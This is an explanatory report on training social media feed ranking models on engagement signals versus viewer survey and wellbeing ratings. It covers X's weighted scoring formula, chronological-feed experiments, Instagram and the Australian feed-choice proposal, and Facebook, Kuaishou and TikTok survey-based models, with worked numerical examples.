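# Training feed ranking models on human wellbeing ratings or on engagement signals

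## How a feed is ranked and what a wellbeing rating measures

A social media feed is the list of posts that a service such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or X shows a person who opens it. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so the service selects and orders them, mainly with a ranking model, a machine-learning model that scores the posts a person could see. Most large platforms train their ranking models to predict engagement signals, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. A platform can instead train or test the model, wholly or partly, on wellbeing ratings. A wellbeing rating is any judgement of whether a post is good for the person who sees it, made by that person, a paid rater or a language model.

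Few platforms collect ratings of wellbeing itself. In surveys, they mostly ask users whether a post was interesting, satisfying or worth the time, and a user can answer those questions differently for the same post.

### From candidate posts to an ordered feed

X's ranking process is the easiest to follow step by step because X has published much of its ranking code in several releases since 2023. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where it depends on a model, list or setting that X left out. The order of the steps is still clear, and other platforms work in much the same way.

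When someone opens the "For You" feed, X first gathers candidate posts, about 1,700 in the version that Bekavac and Mayer audited. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version gathered about 1,500, roughly half of them from accounts the person follows. The rest come from other accounts and resemble posts the person has engaged with before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

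Next, the ranking model predicts what this person would do with each remaining post. In its public description of the code, X (2026) lists fifteen actions, each with its own probability. They include liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, blocking the author, and reporting the post. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, names two simple predictors that often matter most: how often this person has engaged with similar posts, and how often other people have engaged with this one.

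A value formula then turns the separate predictions into one score per post. It is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Li and Gao point out that the probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each action is worth.

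X often changes how much each reaction counts toward a post's score. In 2023 it gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, reported that by August 2026 a reply had fallen to about 5 and a like was still at 0.5, while copying a post's link counted for about 20. The like had risen to 0.708 by early December, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the latest code by a user, Mick. Some weights are negative. Mick puts the August weight on "not interested" at −43.2, so each extra percentage point in the predicted probability that a viewer would mark a post "not interested" took 0.43 off its score, nearly as much as the 0.5 that a like predicted with certainty would have added.

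The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula multiplies the weight on a report by the chance that this viewer will report the post, not by the number of reports other people have made. This corrects a claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which was based on weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like. Reports are also very rare, so without a large weight their probabilities would hardly affect the score.

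Suppose the formula has only two terms, with a weight of 1 on likes and 10 on replies, the same ratio X used in August 2026. For one viewer, the model gives post A a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.10 chance of a reply. Post B has a 0.15 chance of a like and a 0.02 chance of a reply.

- Post A: (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.10) = 1.05
- Post B: (1 × 0.15) + (10 × 0.02) = 0.35

Post A goes well above post B, although the viewer is three times as likely to like B.

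Finally, the system sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments, and keeps the top ones. X, for example, lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and usually those of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. According to the interpretation in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, 50 posts remain after this stage and 35 are shown, with the extras replacing any that late safety checks remove. Cunningham writes that ranking functions typically contain hundreds of such adjustments, including penalties for posts that a classifier marks as spam, offensive or false. A feed "ranked by engagement" is therefore almost never ranked by engagement alone, which matters for any experiment that uses such a feed as its baseline.

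### Four kinds of evidence about a post

X's code also reserves the twelfth slot in the feed for an occasional survey. A survey answer about a post is a different kind of evidence from a click, and there are two other kinds besides these.

| Evidence | Who judges | What they judge | When | How plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement signals | Nobody directly; the platform records what the viewer does | One post, for one viewer | While viewing or just after | Very: even scrolling past leaves a viewing time |
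| Viewer ratings | The viewer | One post, for that viewer | Just after seeing it | Scarce: a small sample of posts shown |
| Rater labels | A person or language model other than the viewer | The post itself | At any time, even before anyone sees it | As many as the platform will pay for |
| Later surveys | The viewer | Their own state, or their time on the platform | Hours to months later | Very scarce: one answer covers a great many posts |

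A viewer rating is a person's own answer to a survey question about a post they have just seen. A rater label is a score that someone else gives the post, usually by following a rubric, a set of written instructions on what to look for and how to score it. Platforms often train a classifier on rater labels and use it to score other posts.

The column on what people judge has the largest consequences. Cunningham sorts ranking metrics by what they describe. Likes and viewer ratings describe one person and one post together. A rater label normally describes only the post, so the post gets the same score for every viewer. This does little harm if the rubric is about spam, but it is a limitation if the question is whether the post is good for whoever sees it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with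 staff from seven platforms, gives the example of diet videos. These may be fine for most people but damaging for someone with an eating disorder, so a single label cannot be right for both.

Survey responses are scarcer than engagement signals, but they can be more representative. A few heavy users produce most of the likes and comments on a platform, so engagement signals over-represent them. A platform can send its survey to a random sample of people and posts, which Cunningham and colleagues count as an advantage of surveys over both engagement signals and control buttons such as "see less". The advantage is only partial, because people still choose whether to answer.

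Later surveys come nearest to the ordinary meaning of "wellbeing". Some measure subjective wellbeing, which is how people say they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. Others ask about people's experience on the platform. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has asked users whether they met bullying, nudity or misinformation in the previous seven days, and YouTube has asked people to rate their experience that day. A platform can't use any of these answers to rank a post directly. Someone who reports a bad month has seen thousands of posts in that time and may also have been affected by work, family or illness, and the platform can't tell the cause from the answer. To use such a survey, it has to give two groups of people different feeds for some time and compare their answers.

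### What the survey questions ask

Viewer ratings are only as informative as the question behind them, and platforms have asked several:

- **Interest.** Facebook has asked whether people want to see more or fewer posts like this one.
- **Satisfaction.** YouTube has asked "What did you think of this video?"
- **Worth your time.** Facebook and Instagram have both asked whether a post was worth the viewer's time.
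- **Good for the world.** Facebook asked this in 2020, about "this kind of post".
- **Good for me.** None of the deployed questions that Cunningham and colleagues list asks whether the post was good for the person who saw it.

A wellbeing rating strictly requires the last question, and the others can't replace it. Someone who reads a neighbour's appeal for blood donors may well call it worth her time and good for the world, and still not want ten more like it tomorrow. At one in the morning she watches a string of comedy clips, enjoys all of them and asks for more, but would admit if asked that they did her no good. The questions differ in whose benefit they concern (hers or everyone's) and in whether they are about the post she has just seen or the ones she would like next.

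Platform staff have seen the same thing in their data. Several participants in a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Answers also differed when people were asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make people angry. Cunningham adds, from experience, that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Even so, views of misinformation fell by 12% when Facebook added predicted answers to the worth-your-time question to its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020.

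Platforms choose the wording of a survey question by trying several versions and comparing the answers with their internal measures of quality and sensitive content. Cunningham thinks this is how the awkward phrase "good for the world" came into use. A question chosen this way may be good at detecting posts the platform already wanted to demote, but that doesn't show that it measures anyone's wellbeing.

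On five-point scales most people answer 4 or 5, and a post does not have to be very good to be "worth your time". YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A figure such as "70% good ratings" therefore means little unless the reader knows both the question and which answers count as "good".

### Three uses of a rating

The mildest use of ratings is to train the ranking model on something else, usually behaviour, and check ratings only to see whether a change made the feed better or worse. Facebook did this with a model that predicted dislike from small negative actions, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Cunningham and colleagues report that adding the prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3%. People outside the platform can also test a feed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees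 With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and then scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. These scores measure agreement with stated values, which again is not the same as wellbeing.

A rating can also serve as a training label, an example of the right answer for a model to learn from. The platform trains a model on its survey answers to predict how any viewer would rate any post, then adds the prediction to the value formula as another term. The technique is the same as for predicting likes. YouTube has described using survey answers this way, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used surveys about individual posts.

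In the two-post example, suppose the model predicts a 0.3 chance that the viewer would give post A a good rating and a 0.7 chance for post B. With weight w on this new term, the scores become:

- Post A: 1.05 + 0.3w
- Post B: 0.35 + 0.7w

B starts 0.70 behind and gains 0.4 on A for every unit of w, so it overtakes A once w exceeds 0.70 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75. Below that weight, the platform can truthfully say that it uses ratings in its ranking, even though the order of these two posts hasn't changed. The threshold also depends on the gap between the model's predictions for the two posts. If it had predicted 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, B would have needed a weight above 7.

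Since the formula is a sum, a post can always make up for a poor rating by scoring higher on something else. At w = 2, B leads A by 1.75 to 1.65. If A's predicted chance of a reply rises from 0.10 to 0.12, its score rises to 1.85 and it leads again, though its rating has not improved. Li and Gao study this property of weighted sums in a simulation of X that focuses on misinformation. They compare changes to the weights with a "gate", a rule that scales down a post's whole score when its predicted replies and quotes are too low. The gate narrowed the advantage of posts linking to unreliable sources, while 74.3% of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried widened it. Their gate does not use ratings, so the result does not directly apply here. But a platform could build a gate that did, and predicted replies could then no longer make up for a poor predicted rating.

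The most ambitious use of ratings is to build a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgements whose score another model is then trained to raise. As before, the first stage is to train a model that predicts ratings. When the predicted rating is a term in the value formula, it is combined with the predicted likes and replies, and staff can turn its weight up or down. When it is a reward, the ranking model produces an order, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the ranking model towards orders that score higher. If predicted ratings were the only reward, training would push B above A however many replies A was likely to draw. A reward model can also score millions of posts that nobody has rated, which gets round the shortage of survey answers. However, its score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about, and the ranking model will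 learn the proxy's mistakes too.

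## The case for ranking by engagement

Engagement signals are also a proxy, but people who defend ranking by engagement can still argue that behaviour is a better guide to what someone wants from a feed than any rating a platform could collect.

### The argument from behaviour

One practical argument for engagement signals is that they are plentiful and reflect each viewer's own reactions. Survey answers are so scarce that a platform has to predict most of them, and its predictions are rough. Cunningham and colleagues report that on one platform, predicted and actual answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Single clicks are also hard to predict, but a platform has far more of them to learn from.

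Clicks also give the model a clear answer to predict, since the viewer either clicked or did not. Cunningham thinks this is one reason platforms were slow to improve quality. Predicting engagement was a well-defined technical problem with a record of success, while judging content was open-ended and hard to validate.

Defenders can also make a weaker argument, that behaviour is hard to fake at scale. Anyone can tick "worth my time" in a second, but pushing a post into strangers' feeds may take watch time and replies from thousands of accounts that look real. However, surveys are also hard to rig if the platform picks respondents at random, and publishers don't need to fake engagement if they can attract real engagement. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the US, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular US pages and groups for African Americans,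 Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted copied content that had high engagement rates.

The deeper argument is about revealed preference, the economists' term for inferring what people want from what they choose. Suppose someone asks for more foreign news in a survey, then scrolls past it every evening to watch cooking videos. On this view, her viewing is better evidence of what she wants, because she gives up time for it, which the survey answer didn't require. She may also have given the answer she thought she ought to give. Cunningham writes that engineers often argue this way and regard evaluating quality as paternalistic. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, notes that Meta and others have repeatedly made a similar argument about feeds themselves, saying that users claim to prefer a non-algorithmic feed but engage less when they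 have one.

Ranking by behaviour also seems to spare a platform the politically risky task of deciding what is good for people. In 2016 critics attacked Facebook for using human judgement to pick "trending" topics, and Cunningham recalls that the company then shut down many other projects that relied on it. In 2020 Facebook told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and talk only about user preferences. But staff still have to set the weights in the value formula, as they did at X when they cut the weight on replies.

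Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back over days or months, is the best reply to the objection that people click before they know what they are getting. Cunningham writes that if shops sold apples only by their looks, we would get delicious-looking apples that taste bland. But by the next day, customers know how the apple tasted. Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the workshop report, argues in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it.

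Platforms judge themselves by retention too. Cunningham says their leaders would give up substantial engagement for more daily users. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

Retention is better evidence than clicks, though people also return out of habit or because their friends are there. Someone who opens Instagram every morning chooses it over whatever else she could do at that moment. Her choice doesn't show that she prefers the current ranking to a different one, because she couldn't choose between them.

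### Experiments with chronological feeds

Platforms have offered one alternative, a feed that puts the newest posts first. They give it to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Cunningham puts the usual long-term advantage of engagement ranking at 1–9% more daily users and 10–99% more time spent. The published results from platforms' own data are more specific:

| Experiment | Duration | Result on the chronological feed |
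|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | Time spent down 3% and still falling; engagement down about 20% |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 20% on average |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | Time spent down 10% on average |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

In the best-known experiments, run during the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that these users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active there. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of views that went to untrustworthy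 sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Guess and colleagues detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

These results are good evidence that ranking increases use, but they don't isolate the effect of predicting engagement. The ordinary feeds also penalized poor content, which may explain much of the difference in untrustworthy posts. Most of the chronological feeds kept some filters and rules about variety. The experiments also measured only viewers, so they missed any effect on the people who post.

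The public figures also cover time spent and posts seen, not retention. Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 experiments reported the effect on daily users. Workshop participants said their own long-running experiments showed substantially lower retention, lasting for months or years, but those experiments are private. Their testimony is still fairly convincing, since the workshop report argues for greater use of other signals, and overstating the benefits of engagement would have weakened that argument.

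X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could test the question without the platform's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active US users in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The final sample was 4,965 people.

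Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the other way lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The index came from survey answers about people's use of X, so it can't be compared with the percentages from platforms' own logs. The survey also asked about life satisfaction, and neither switch significantly affected subjective wellbeing.

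Another result complicates the argument from revealed preference. People who switched to the algorithm became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 SD on a combined index, and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues argue that users keep following these accounts after they turn the algorithm off, so the posts keep appearing. A platform would normally treat following an account as strong evidence of what someone wants, because it is a deliberate act, but here the feed had helped to produce that evidence. A defender could reply that the algorithm introduced people to accounts they turned out to like, which also fits the data.

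### Mosseri and the Australian proposal

This old comparison became a political issue in September 2026, when the Australian government published a draft of its Digital Duty of Care bill. Platforms would have to notify users about control over their feeds, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*. ACS, the Australian professional body for computing, expects a pop-up that offers a choice between an algorithmic feed and one with only the accounts a person follows, and reports fines of up to A$109.2 million for breaches. The draft would not make the followed-accounts feed the default, according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*, although the Greens and safety advocates had wanted that.

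Anika Wells, the communications minister, later defended the plan in a speech, saying that platforms "have been optimized for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, responded to the proposal on September 10 at a briefing for Australian journalists. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, reports his claim that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. Mosseri said that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm such a feed and drown out creators, and friends even more. Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, quotes this explanation at more length.

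Mosseri's 50% figure is compatible with the 10% fall in time spent on Instagram in 2020, because it was the top of a range and engagement can fall much more than time spent. In Facebook's 2018 experiment, engagement fell by about 20% while time spent fell by 3%.

Constantin objects that reducing time on the platform is the bill's goal, so a fall in engagement doesn't count against it. That seems right about engagement but not about satisfaction. If people like Instagram less without ranking, they have lost something, even by the standard of those who want them to use it less. But satisfaction with an app is not the same as wellbeing, and how much people have lost depends on the question Instagram asked.

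A sharp drop in satisfaction would also be unusual. Cunningham and colleagues found agreement that most ranking changes barely move surveys of satisfaction with a platform. Even Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the share of people giving the top answer by only 0.5%. Removing ranking is a much larger change than most, so Mosseri's claim is plausible, but it needs published numbers to support it.

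Mosseri's point about brands is stronger. A chronological feed favours the accounts that post most often, and these rarely belong to friends. Constantin replies that Instagram created the problem by rewarding professional accounts for posting in volume, and that these accounts will keep doing so after Instagram drops the ranking. If so, a chronological feed would be worse now than if Instagram had never ranked posts, and users who switched to it would still face the problem.

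None of this is much evidence about a feed ranked by ratings. A chronological feed discards every prediction about the viewer, and Australia's version would also discard every post from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. A feed ranked by ratings could still use predictions and include those posts, changing only what the model predicts. The comparison shows only that people use a feed more when a model ranks it.

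### What platform staff agreed on

The workshop report by Cunningham and colleagues is the closest thing to an inside view of that question. The workshop's 18 participants came from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute, and included former staff of an eighth platform. They spent eight hours revising 20 draft propositions, and the authors then looked for public evidence for each.

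Participants agreed that some engagement signals contribute more to retention than others. The more valuable ones take time, effort or intent, such as a long comment rather than a short one, a bookmark or a follow. But there is no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise retention. Experiments would have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations of weights. Past data cover many more cases, but people who comment a lot differ from others in ways that the platform can't fully correct for.

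They also agreed that giving weight to quality scores for the post itself, such as clickbait or spam scores, often raises long-term retention. Facebook tested this by removing some of these scores from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube saw the same pattern when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's.

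Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. After that long, both experiments would probably have favoured the feed with less quality control. Ravi Iyer, another co-author and a former Meta employee, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years.

Cunningham's earlier note contains a simple model of why engagement and quality can both help retention even when they pull against each other. Put every measure on a standard scale and assume that they are jointly normal, so that straight lines describe how they relate. Let E be the correlation between a post's predicted engagement and its effect on retention, Q the same correlation for a second signal, and C the correlation between the two signals. The best estimate of the post's effect on retention is then

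a × engagement + b × second signal

where a = (E − CQ) ÷ (1 − C²) and b = (Q − CE) ÷ (1 − C²).

Suppose E is 0.3 and Q is 0.2. If the second signal is a quality score that tends to be low when engagement is high, with C at −0.3, then a is 0.40 and b is 0.32, so the quality score should get four-fifths as much weight as engagement. If the second signal is a survey answer that mostly agrees with engagement, with C at 0.5, then a is 0.27 and b is only 0.07. The survey adds little, although on its own it predicts retention as well as the quality score does. So a platform that cares only about retention gains most from ratings that predict who will stay but don't correlate strongly with engagement. In Cunningham's experience, answers to most survey questions correlate highly with engagement but still add something.

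Participants at several platforms also said that at least one of their models for predicting answers to surveys about individual posts correlated with long-term retention. Other models did not, depending on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention. This correlation matters most to a platform deciding whether to use viewer ratings, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for it.

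The evidence is better for "diverse engagement", the idea that a post is likely to be good if people who usually disagree with each other engage with it. In a 2020 study, Facebook found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than comments with a uniform one. This supports part of the case for engagement, since the signal comes entirely from behaviour, but the platform must look at who engaged as well as how many people did.

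Workshop participants could say much less about wellbeing. They agreed that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove feeds have no such effects, partly because experiments on individuals miss changes in what publishers produce. They also found little public information about using people's later survey answers to steer a feed towards long-term wellbeing.

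## The case for training on viewers' own ratings

Platforms have published much more about surveys about individual posts. Supporters of training ranking models on the answers argue that viewers are the best judges of their own experience, and that being asked gives them a moment to correct an impulse.

### Why ask the viewer

Behaviour is often ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys: she may like the awards, the artist or the dress. *SAQRec*, a 2024 paper by Zhang, Shi and colleagues written partly at the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou, describes two more problems with the like button. The button has no opposite, so the platform has to guess what a missing like means. People can also see how many likes a post already has, and may like it because others did. A survey offers both "yes" and "no", and respondents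 can't see each other's answers. Many platforms have buttons for negative feedback, but on most of these platforms only a few percent of users ever use them.

Supporters of surveys also respond to the argument from revealed preference by pointing out that viewers often watch a video only to find out what it is. If someone watches forty seconds of a recipe before learning that it is an advertisement for a pan, the platform records forty seconds of interest. A survey question afterwards lets her rate the video based on what she has learned.

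How much reflection a survey allows depends on when it appears. In the 2021 announcement *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta says that Facebook's surveys largely take place outside the immediate reaction to a post, and gives this as a reason to trust them. Kuaishou engineers Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. They want the immediate reaction, citing the theory of experienced utility, which holds that the way to learn how an experience feels is to ask the person having it. Their one-tap question appears at the bottom of the video while it plays. The answer is good evidence of how a viewer feels about the video, but the format gives them little time for second thoughts, which can differ from their first.

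The argument is also broader than the surveys, which mostly measure interest in one post or satisfaction with it. A viewer knows best whether she enjoyed a video, but it is harder for her to judge whether watching an hour of such videos every night is good for her, and a survey about one video doesn't measure that.

### Facebook's surveys from 2015 to 2021

By 2015 Facebook was showing people two stories that could appear in their feeds and asking which they would rather see. Tas and Chiraphadhanakul explain in *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* that staff compared each answer with the order the ranking would have chosen. If people picked the lower-ranked story, the ranking needed work.

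Facebook then began to use some of the survey answers in its ranking. It was surveying tens of thousands of people a day and asked them to compare a viral post with another post. A hoax could collect many comments and reshares even though most people surveyed would rather have seen something else. If enough of them said so, Facebook could move the hoax down in people's feeds. It did not boost viral posts that people preferred.

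The method combined viewers' answers into a single judgment of a post. This judgment worked much like a rater label, since it could lower the post in the feed even for people who would have enjoyed it. The method also suits only viral posts, because an ordinary post reaches too few people to collect enough answers.

*Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) describes how Facebook asked people which posts were worth their time and looked for signs that went with a "yes". It used these signs to predict which posts each person would find worthwhile, starting with links in May 2019 and adding photos and videos in August. Facebook also asked people to list their closest friends. It found that close friends tended to appear in the same photos, check in at the same places and keep reacting to the same posts, and it used these patterns to guess whose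 posts other people would want to see. In further surveys, it asked people how interested they were in a Page they followed and how important a group was to them. From July 2020, Facebook combined survey answers with hides and reports to predict which posts a person would rather not see.

In 2021 Facebook widened its questions again. Gupta announced tests that asked whether a post was inspirational, and whether people wanted more or fewer posts about topics such as cooking, sport or politics. Staff also planned to look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what they wanted to see less of. The question about inspiration comes closest to asking whether a post did the viewer any good. Gupta's example is a quotation about community that moves someone to spend more time volunteering. But Facebook was asking whether people felt inspired, which they can do without acting on it.

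Facebook was not typical of the industry. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute commentary based partly on conversations with platform designers, describes survey signals in recommendation as "far from pervasive". Surveys take more work than engagement data, the answers are noisy and often too few to be statistically significant, and frequent questions annoy people. Many platforms therefore use surveys to gauge general sentiment but not to rank content. Exceptions include Pinterest, which uses surveys about "inspiration" and "relevance" to evaluate new models before launch, and the dating app Hinge, which asks people how their dates went.

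This conflicts less than it seems to with the workshop, where five of seven platforms said they used surveys about individual posts. The workshop brought together large platforms with staff already interested in such signals, whereas the institute also looked at small services, where the shortage of survey answers is much worse.

### Learning from very few answers

Even a very large platform gets few survey answers. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou attaches a survey to about 0.5% of video views and that people respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys. That is fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views, and the answers are spread over a huge number of people and videos.

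A ranking model learns by slightly adjusting its weights after each batch of examples. If engineers just add the survey answers to the usual data, thousands of adjustments from clicks and watch time outweigh each adjustment from an answer. Counting every answer 10,000 times would correct the imbalance, but the model would then tend to memorise the few people who answered.

Engineers usually make up for the small number of survey answers by relying mostly on behavioural data. A model trained on billions of clicks already represents each person and video in detail, as lists of numbers called embeddings. Zhang and colleagues take these embeddings from an existing recommendation model, freeze them, and train a separate satisfaction model to predict answers to "Are you satisfied with this video?" Because the embeddings already capture what a cooking video is and who watches them, the satisfaction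 model only has to learn from the survey answers which combinations of person and video tend to get a "yes".

The satisfaction model then predicts an answer for every view without a survey, and the main model trains to predict both real clicks and these filled-in answers. Zhang and colleagues also use the predictions to sort each person's past clicks, separating videos the person probably enjoyed from those they probably disliked. They compare the satisfaction model to the reward models used to train language models. In a seven-day test on Kuaishou, the method increased watch time and the ratio of positive to negative feedback.

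Filling in missing answers with predictions makes the data appear to contain more viewers' opinions than it does. If the satisfaction model wrongly predicts that people who watch football dislike interviews, the main model will be trained on that mistake thousands of times, each time labelled as a viewer's opinion.

### Correcting for who answers

A platform that surveys users at random still can't control who answers. Suppose it surveys 500 heavy users and 500 light users, once each. Of the heavy users, 10% answer, and 80% of those are satisfied. Of the light users, 2% answer, and 40% of those are satisfied.

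| | Surveyed | Answers | Satisfied | Weight per answer | Weighted answers | Weighted satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 500 | 400 |
| Light users | 500 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 500 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 44 | | 1,000 | 600 |

The raw satisfaction rate is 44 out of 60, or 73%. But heavy users gave five-sixths of the answers, although they are only half of the people surveyed. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by weighting each answer by 1 divided by the probability that the person would respond. A heavy user's answer counts 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 times, and a light user's counts 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 times. The weighted rate is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

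The same weights work in training. Training reduces the model's loss, which is normally the average of its errors over all the answers. With weighting, each error is first divided by the probability that the user answers, so an error about a light user adds five times as much to the loss as the same error about a heavy user.

In practice, the platform doesn't know these probabilities and has to predict them. *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early detailed account from TikTok, describes a "survey-submit model" that estimates how likely each person is to answer a survey. One of the model's most important inputs is the number of surveys the person has answered before. TikTok ran two surveys. The satisfaction survey asked people whether they liked a video they had just watched, and the other asked whether the video was suitable for the platform and, if not, why.

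Yu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Weighting raised the AUC for the satisfaction survey from 0.742 to 0.766. Among the quarter of people least likely to answer, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855. A correction should help most in this group, but these people also supply the fewest answers to test on, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

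In live tests, the weighted model cut the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate by 3.53% and the share that called one sexual by 1.44%. After the full survey system launched, reports fell by 1.75% and clicks on "dislike" by 2.57%. The drops in reports and dislikes are the most convincing results because every viewer can report or dislike a video.

Large weights make estimates unstable. In the table, replacing one dissatisfied light user with a satisfied one would move the weighted rate by five points. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability, a common practice called clipping. With a minimum of 5%, a light user's answer would count 20 times instead of 50. The estimate would be steadier, but it would be 480 out of 700, or 69%, which brings back much of the bias.

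Weighting also assumes that, among people who look alike to the platform, those who answer are as satisfied, on average, as those who don't. Suppose light users answer mostly when a video has annoyed them, and 60% of the light users who don't answer were satisfied. The true rate for everyone is then about 70%, so the raw figure of 73% is three points too high, while the weighted figure of 60% is ten points too low. A platform can't detect this from the survey alone, because it has no ratings from the people who didn't answer.

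No weighting helps with careless answers either. Yu and colleagues name random responses as a limitation that they had not yet dealt with.

### Facebook's model of "true interest"

Facebook built its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model for Reels, its short videos. A 2025 paper, *Improve the Personalization of Large-Scale Ranking Systems by Integrating User Survey Feedback*, sets out the method, and Facebook described it on its engineering blog in January 2026. Facebook shows a one-question survey in randomly chosen viewing sessions: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Facebook collects thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for sampling and for people who don't respond.

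Before training, engineers turn each answer into a yes or a no. This discards the difference between neighbouring points on the scale, but it also removes some noise, because one person's 4 may be another's 5. The choice of cut-off affects what the model learns. If most people answer 4 or 5, counting both as "yes" would teach the model to avoid bad matches, while counting only 5 would teach it to look for excellent ones.

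UTIS is a small model that takes the main model's predictions of likes, shares and other actions, along with some new features of the person and the video, and estimates the probability that the person would answer "yes". It mostly learns how well each predicted action indicates interest. It might learn, for example, that finishing a long video is a good sign and that a like on a very popular one means little. Staff normally make these judgements when they set weights by hand. A few thousand answers a day are enough to teach a model this, though they couldn't teach it to rank videos from scratch.

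Facebook compared UTIS with the rule of thumb it had used before to infer interests from behaviour. Accuracy, the share of all videos classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Precision, the share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real matches that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. From these three figures one can work out how many videos really were matches, and the old and new results both give about 39%. For 1,000 rated videos, the figures come to roughly this:

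| | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 369 | 411 |
| Predicted matches that viewers confirmed | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Videos classified correctly | 595 | 715 |

About 61% of the videos were not matches, so a rule that always answered "no match" would have been slightly more accurate than Facebook's old rule. Even with years of behavioural data, the platform was poor at telling what interested people. The improvement also looks smaller against this baseline, which UTIS beats by about 11 points. More than a third of the matches UTIS predicts are still wrong.

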